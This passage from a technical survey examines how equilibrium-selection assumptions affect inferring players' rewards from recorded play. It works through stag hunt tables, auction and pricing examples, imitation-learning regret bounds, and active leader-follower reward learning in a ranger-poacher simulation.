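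The same design with a stag hunt would supply much of the missing evidence. An experimenter could let pairs play until some settle on stag and others on hare, hide the payoff for a shared stag, and test whether each method can recover it from the hare pairs. Regret alone wouldn't identify this payoff. Hunters who always choose hare have zero regret at every *x*, so the weighted average returns the middle of whatever range the analyst considered. Nisan and Noti also point out that players in a repeated game can sustain cooperation by threats and have high regret while doing well.

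### The hunters under each assumption

Without such an experiment, we can still calculate what the assumptions imply for the two hare records. In the table, the analyst knows that a hare is worth 1 and that a lone stag hunter gets 0, and estimates *x*. The logistic methods use the correct β of 3.

| Assumption | Hare every time | Hare with probability 0.929 |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth** | **2** | **2** |
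| Some Nash equilibrium | Any value | 14 |
| One team | At most 1 | No value fits |
| Coordination equilibrium | At most 1 | No value fits |
| Adversarial equilibrium | Any value | No value fits |
| Best Nash equilibrium (utilitarian program) | At most 1 | 14 |
| Solver that returns (stag, stag) if it can | Below 1 | No value fits |
| One hunter leads | At most 1 | No value fits |
| Zero-sum game | Any value | No value fits |
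| Maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium | Below 1 | 7 |
| LSBRE, full likelihood | Falls without limit | 0.27 |
| LSBRE, pseudolikelihood | Any value | 0.14 |
| Quantal response to the recorded partner | Any value | 2 |
| Low regret, averaged over 0 to 10 | 5 | About 5 |

No assumption recovers the true value of *x* from hunters who always choose hare. Most assumptions that specify which equilibrium the hunters reached put the value of a shared stag at or below that of a hare, so an analyst relying on them would advise the pair to keep hunting hare. Assumptions that leave *x* open are uninformative but not wrong.

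The noisy record separates the assumptions better. "No value fits" is a useful result because the analyst then knows to drop the assumption. The estimates of 14, 7, 0.27 and 0.14 are more dangerous because they look like ordinary answers. Only quantal response gives the correct value of 2, but it has an unfair advantage because the noisy record was generated from a quantal response equilibrium with the same β. The matched methods in the grid games also succeeded on data generated under their own assumptions.

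## Using an inferred reward with other players or another equilibrium

How much a wrong selection assumption matters depends on how someone uses the inferred reward. For example, the analyst who assumed a coordination equilibrium saw the hunters always choose hare and inferred payoffs of 1.5 each for a shared stag and a shared hare. The true payoffs are 2 for the stag and 1 for the hare, and the analyst's other payoffs are right.

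| Question | Analyst's answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why do the hunters choose hare? | A shared stag is no better | Neither gains by switching alone |
| What should two new hunters be trained to do? | Either animal, together | Hunt stag together |
| What happens if a hare loses 0.1 of its value? | Both switch to stag | Both keep hunting hare |
| What should a newcomer do with a partner who always hunts hare? | Hunt hare | Hunt hare |

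The analyst's payoffs fit the record perfectly but explain it wrongly, because they don't reflect that both hunters would be better off hunting stag together.

New hunters trained on these payoffs could settle on either animal. Both outcomes are equilibria of the true game, so the Nash gap is zero either way. An arbitrary reward from the feasible set can be worse because it can create equilibria that the true game lacks, as in Proposition 3.4 of Freihaut and Ramponi.

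An analyst who predicts play after a change uses the equilibrium selection assumption twice, first to infer the payoffs and then to predict the new behavior. The two errors canceled for the drivers choosing between two roads, but they don't cancel for the hunters. If hare becomes slightly less valuable, this breaks the tie in the analyst's inferred payoffs, so the analyst expects the hunters to switch to stag. The real hunters keep hunting hare because a lone stag hunter still gets nothing.

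A newcomer needs the least knowledge when responding to the same people. If the partner will keep hunting hare, the newcomer needs to know only the payoffs against a hare hunter. If the partner might start hunting stag when the newcomer does, the newcomer also needs to know how much the partner values a shared stag.

### Rewards that hold against any opponent

IESAR's theorem covers only the recorded opponents, so Fu and colleagues ask whether an inferred reward would still be useful against other opponents. In their game of Chicken, the inferred payoffs describe a cooperative game in which driver 2 would go straight even if the other driver did too.

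Their measure, player-agnostic rationality, compares the best payoff a player could get under the inferred reward *R̂*ᵢ with the best payoff under the true reward *R*ᵢ. A reward passes at level ε if

$$\Big|\max_{\pi_i}\hat R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\max_{\pi_i}R_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\Big|<\epsilon\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and all opponents' strategies } \pi_{-i}.$$

This measure compares the best payoffs available under two rewards, which can be equal even when the rewards favor different actions. For example, swapping a hunter's payoffs for stag and hare leaves the best available payoff unchanged for every partner. The measured error is therefore zero, but a hunter who follows the swapped payoffs would choose the wrong animal. Conversely, adding 1 to every payoff gives an error of 1 without changing any choice.

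A more direct test is how much a player would lose, under the true payoffs, by choosing the best reply under the inferred ones. Under the coordination method's payoffs, hare is the best reply unless the partner hunts stag more than 75% of the time, while the true threshold is 50%. A hunter who relies on these payoffs can lose at most 0.5 per hunt. With a reward that always makes hare the best reply, like the one IESAR would infer, the hunter loses 1 per hunt against a partner who always hunts stag.

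Fu and colleagues suggest two ways to get a reward that passes their measure. One is to record the same player against different opponents. The other, which they test, is to restrict the possible rewards so that each equilibrium corresponds to only one reward.

### Auctions

Auctions suit the second approach because the analyst knows the rules and needs to infer only what the item is worth to each bidder. Bids are also continuous, so generally only one valuation makes a given bid optimal, whereas the hunters' choice between two animals gives only an inequality.

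In the simulation, four bidders drew their valuations from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1, 1.33, 1.66 and 2. The bidders learned to play against one another, and the method then inferred their mean valuations from their bids. The estimates approached the true means in first-price, second-price and generalized second-price auctions.

Fu and colleagues tested the inferred rewards against new opponents in a first-price auction. They lowered the mean valuations of bidder 1's three rivals by 1 and computed the new equilibrium. The table shows bidder 1's average payoff.

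| What guides bidder 1 | Recorded rivals | Weaker rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True valuation | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Inferred valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Inferred reward, neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Copied strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |

Using the inferred valuation earned 99% of the attainable payoff against the weaker rivals, while using the neural network's reward earned 79%. The network's reward did no better than copying the observed behavior, so inferring a reward helped only when the analyst also knew its form.

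The simulated bidders behaved as the model assumed, unlike the people in Nisan and Noti's auctions. Restricting the rewards also doesn't always identify them. For example, if the players always hunt hare, an analyst can't determine *x*, the value of a shared stag, even when every other payoff is known.

### Why copying the players isn't enough

Someone who only wants agents that behave like the recorded players could copy their behavior without inferring rewards. This avoids the selection assumption, because the agents reproduce whichever equilibrium the players were in. But it doesn't determine what the agents should do in situations that weren't recorded.

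Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study a mediator that recommends actions to a group, like an app that routes drivers. Write *J*ᵢ(σ) for agent *i*'s expected total reward when everyone follows the recommendations σ, and *J*ᵢ(σ, φᵢ) when agent *i* alone applies a deviation φᵢ. The two criteria are

$$\text{value gap}=\max_i\big[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)\big],\qquad \text{regret}(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\big[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)\big],$$

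where σ_E is the expert's policy. The regret gap is the learner's regret minus the expert's. The value gap is enough if everyone obeys, but the regret gap matters if people may deviate.

For example, suppose two sellers each earn 2 per round at high prices and 1 at low prices. If one undercuts the other, the undercutter earns 3 and the other earns 0. They keep prices high because any cut would start a permanent price war. With a discount factor of 0.99, high prices are worth 200 to each seller. A cut would earn 3 once and 1 per round afterwards, which is worth 102.

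The record therefore never shows a price war. A program could match the record exactly and still keep its price high after a rival cuts its own. The program's value gap would be zero, but a rival could undercut it forever and earn 300, so its regret would be 100. Tang and colleagues prove more generally that a learner can match the expert's frequencies of states and actions exactly and still have a regret gap proportional to the number of steps *H*.

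Their guarantees depend on what the learner can find out about unvisited states. In the table, ε is the error that each method leaves in its own training objective, and *u* bounds how much a single step's deviation can cost when the expert handles the aftermath. The coverage condition requires the expert to visit every state with probability at least β. (This β is not the rationality parameter.)

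| Method | What it needs for low regret | Value gap | Regret gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the joint policy | Coverage | ε*H*² | ε*uH*/β |
| Inverse reinforcement learning on the joint policy | Coverage | ε*H* | ε*uH*/β |
| MALICE | Coverage | | ε*uH* |
| BLADES | An expert who answers questions | | ε*uH* |

Inverse reinforcement learning has a better value-gap bound than copying the expert does, but the same regret-gap bound, because practicing in the environment doesn't reveal what the expert would have done after a deviation. MALICE gives more weight to recorded states that deviations would make more common, and BLADES asks the expert what to do in the states that deviations lead to.

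Anyone who knew the sellers' payoffs could work out that a low price is the right response to a price cut. But a record without a price war provides little information about the payoffs during one.

### What the demonstrations must cover

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, measure how much of the game a record must cover, mainly for two-player zero-sum games. Their coefficient *C* compares how often each state occurs in two situations: when both experts play, and when one expert faces an opponent whose strategy is a best response to the learner's copy of that expert. *C* is the largest such ratio, added up over the two players. With *N* recorded trajectories, copying has a Nash gap of at most

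$$\frac{8\,C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|S||A|\log^2(2|S|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability 1 − δ, where |*S*| is the number of states and |*A*| the larger number of actions. If a best response leads to a state the experts never visit, *C* is infinite and the bound says nothing.

With unlimited data, the copies become exact on the states the experts visit, and the paper then measures *C* with best responses to the experts. If each expert's strategy is the only best response to the other's, both ratios equal 1. *C* can be infinite only if some other strategy is also a best response and leads to states the experts never visit. For any method that learns only from recorded play, the paper constructs a game of this kind where the expected Nash gap is at least 1/(1−γ), even with unlimited data and full knowledge of how actions change the state. Someone who knew the game's true rewards could instead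 compute a minimax strategy, which is safe against any opponent.

The authors tested this in the game from their proof by changing how the experts mixed its two pure equilibria, which changes *C*. Copying failed when *C* was infinite, but when *C* was finite it could need less data than their interactive method, MURMAIL. Mixing two equilibria in the record misled the methods for inferring the hunters' payoffs, but here it helps because the data cover more states. The authors suggest learning from several equilibria as one remedy, but consider such data rarely realistic.

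MURMAIL avoids the dependence on *C* by querying the experts. It holds one player's current policy fixed, steers the other player toward states where that policy differs most from the expert's, and asks what the expert would do there. To bring the Nash gap below ε, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁸ answers, compared with 1/ε⁴ for a version that can compute exact best responses. At ε = 0.1, that is 100 million answers compared with 10,000, not counting factors that depend on the size of the game.

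Knowing which states are alike can reduce the coverage needed. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes states and actions by known features and measures coverage over those features. An unvisited state then does no harm if the record contains states with similar features. But features that make all states look alike can't describe most games. The paper's interactive method with neural networks clearly outperformed copying in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

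### When zero imitation error gives an equilibrium

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove that a perfect copy of an equilibrium is itself an equilibrium if it matches the experts' frequencies of states and actions and the experts visit every state. Neither condition alone is enough.

Matching only how often the experts visit each state can fail even when they visit every state. In the paper's three-state example, two cooperating experts both choose the first action and visit the states equally often. If player 2 switches to the second action, the states still occur equally often, but each player's average reward falls from 2/3 to −1. With γ = 0.99, the resulting policies have a Nash gap of at least 167.

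With small errors, even a known game is hard to analyze. Computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. An upper bound is available if every expert's strategy is best whatever the others do. With *n* players and a copying error of at most ε per player, the Nash gap is then at most 2*n*ε/(1−γ)². For other games, the paper adds a term for how far the best replies can move:

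$$\text{Nash gap}\le\frac{2n\epsilon+\delta(\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here δ(ε) is the largest change in any player's best reply when the others' policies change by ε, averaged over the states the experts visit. For hunters who always choose hare, δ(ε) is zero for every ε below 1, because hare remains the best reply until the partner hunts stag half the time. Copying them is therefore safe, but the copies will also fail to reach the better equilibrium.

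At the hunters' coin-toss equilibrium, δ(ε) is 1 for any small error, because the slightest change makes one animal the better reply. But a hunter would gain almost nothing by switching to that animal, so the bound can greatly overstate the damage. The authors don't claim the bound is tight. They suggest that regularization, such as an entropy bonus, makes best replies change more smoothly.

### What one leader strategy cannot reveal

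The Nash gap holds the other players fixed, so it doesn't measure how well a player can plan for their reactions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault et al., October 2026) studies a leader and a logistic follower. It measures how much the leader loses by committing to the strategy that would be best if the inferred follower reward were correct, instead of the strategy that is actually best.

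Their impossibility result uses a pair of games in which a leader and a follower each choose between two actions. The leader earns 1 whenever the follower picks *b*₁. Let *q* be the probability that the leader plays its first action, and let *p* be the value of *q* in the recorded play. The follower's advantage from picking *b*₁ is *q* − *p* in one game and *p* − *q* in the other. Both advantages are zero in the recorded play, so the follower picks each action with probability 1/2 in both games, and no amount of such data can distinguish the games.

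With *p* = 0.5 and a follower at β = 3, the best leader strategy is *q* = 1 in one game and *q* = 0 in the other. Each earns 0.82 in the game where it is best and 0.18 in the other, while *q* = 0.5 earns 0.5 in both. Every strategy therefore falls at least 0.32 short of the best payoff in at least one game. More generally, no method that samples a single leader strategy can guarantee, with probability above 1/2, a loss below a constant that depends only on β. For β = 3 the paper's constant is 0.15.

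A leader who varies its strategy can do better. Suppose hunter 1 leads and hunts stag with probability *q*. As with the noisy hunters, repeating the same *q* only measures one equation more precisely. That equation has two unknowns, the advantage of hare when the partner hunts hare and the advantage of stag when the partner hunts stag. A second value of *q* gives a second equation, just as a new partner would. Sampling errors matter less when the two values are further apart.

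Varied play also helps when only *x* is unknown. If the analyst knows β = 3 and every other payoff, they can already estimate *x* from the noisy record, but the estimate improves slowly because hunter 1 rarely hunts stag. After 1,000 hunts the typical error would be about 0.6, compared with about 0.04 if hunter 1 hunted stag 70% of the time.

### Choosing informative strategies

The active algorithm starts with a warm-up that spreads the leader's strategies over the game. In each later round, it estimates the follower's reward weights by maximum likelihood and picks the leader strategy for which the follower's reply should reduce the remaining uncertainty the most. A strategy is informative if the follower's options in response differ in their features and more than one has a good chance of being chosen.

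After *K* rounds, the leader's loss is at most of order *d*/√*K* with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *d* is the number of weights. No method can do better than order √(*d*/*K*) in the worst case. The two bounds differ by a factor of √*d*, but in both, halving the loss takes four times as many rounds. The theorem also requires a warm-up whose length grows exponentially with β times the size of the weights, because a follower that responds sharply to differences in reward rarely takes its worse options. In the experiments, the warm-up made little difference.

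### Rangers and poachers

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon based on recorded elephant movements. The park is a 5 × 5 grid with 23 accessible cells. The rangers choose a mixture of 23 patrol schedules of ten steps each, and the poacher then picks a cell by the logistic rule with β about 2.2. The poacher's reward for a cell is proportional to the cell's value times (1 − 2*c*/3), where *c* is the fraction of the cell that the patrol covers. The learner has to infer the weights on coverage, value and their product.

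| Method | Rangers' strategy in the data |
|---|---|
| Active | Chosen each round to be informative |
| Online random | A new random strategy each round |
| Fixed random | One random strategy throughout |
| Fixed-expert maximum likelihood | The optimal strategy for the true game |
| Follower-only least squares | Quantal response equilibrium |
| Zero-sum least squares, after Liao and colleagues | Quantal response equilibrium, with the rangers' actions also observed |

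The last three methods had an advantage because the game had already been solved for them. The zero-sum method was also given twice as many actions, and its zero-sum assumption held during training, when the rangers' reward was the negative of the poacher's.

In the paper's plots, which cover 50 runs with up to 1,600 poacher actions, the active method roughly matched or beat every other method on the original objective, and fixed-expert maximum likelihood came closest. The paper then tested ten other ranger objectives that prioritized the cells differently, without collecting new data. On these, the active method clearly outperformed the fixed-expert methods.

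This experiment tests how fast the methods learn, and the impossibility result probably doesn't apply to it. One ranger strategy gives 22 equations for three weights, so a fixed strategy can generally meet the rank condition and identify the reward.

A synthetic game in the same paper is closer to the hunters' problem. The leader earns 0.75 from any of its safe actions, whatever the follower does. Its one risky action earns 1 if the follower cooperates, which happens 88% of the time, but the leader can learn this only by trying that action. The active method found the risky action quickly, while the two random baselines fell further behind as the number of safe actions grew.

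### When probing isn't possible

The active method requires a leader who can commit to a strategy and a follower who knows that strategy and responds by a logistic rule with known β. A poacher who realized that the rangers were experimenting could respond misleadingly. Interactive imitation requires even more, since the learner has to control all the players in turn and query the experts. Bergerault and colleagues consider this control unrealistic when some players are adversaries.

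Probing can also lower hunter 1's earnings. If hunter 2 learns hunter 1's strategy before each hunt, as the model assumes, hunter 1 earns about 1.4 per hunt by hunting stag 70% of the time, which is more than a hare is worth. But if hunter 2 takes weeks to notice, hunter 1 loses 1 on nearly every stag hunt until then.

An analyst who has only past records can't probe the players and must rely on variation that arose on its own, such as a change of partner. Probing live players can also change their behavior. If hunter 1 hunts stag often enough to reveal what a shared stag is worth to hunter 2, the pair may switch to stag permanently.
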